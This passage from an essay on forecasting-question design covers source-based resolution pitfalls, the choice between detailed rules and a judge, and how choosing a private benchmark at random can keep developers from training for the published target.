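Earlier forecasters had the same problem. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) questioned the relevance of a measure based on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, because most of them run scientific simulations and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. Forecasters in the tournament also overestimated growth in compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks. If they still do, their forecasts will be too high on the compute question and too low on PortBench.

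Requiring confirmation from a specific source can also make a question resolve incorrectly. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as No. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* therefore asks question writers whether they want to forecast what the source reports or the true answer, with the true answer as the default. The compute question follows that default, so a missing Epoch AI entry doesn't mean No. The gap question is deliberately about the index, since general capability has no true value to look up.

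Another solution is to state the purpose of a question and let a judge settle the details later. *Systematizing epistemics* argues that question writers should choose openly between detailed rules and general principles, instead of defaulting to detailed rules. A judge can handle surprises, such as a new kind of licence, better than detailed rules can, but forecasters then also have to predict how the judge will rule. For questions about parity, detailed rules with a short statement of purpose seem best, because many past disputes were about definitions that the question writer could have settled in advance.

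Another problem is that developers can train for a published target. They are unlikely to do this for a small forecasting question alone, but they might for a benchmark that customers and governments also watch. Keeping the test questions private helps, although developers can still train on similar tasks. Whoever writes the forecasting question could name several private tests in advance and pick one at random after the weights are released. Developers would then have to prepare for all of them, which is closer to improving the model's general ability.
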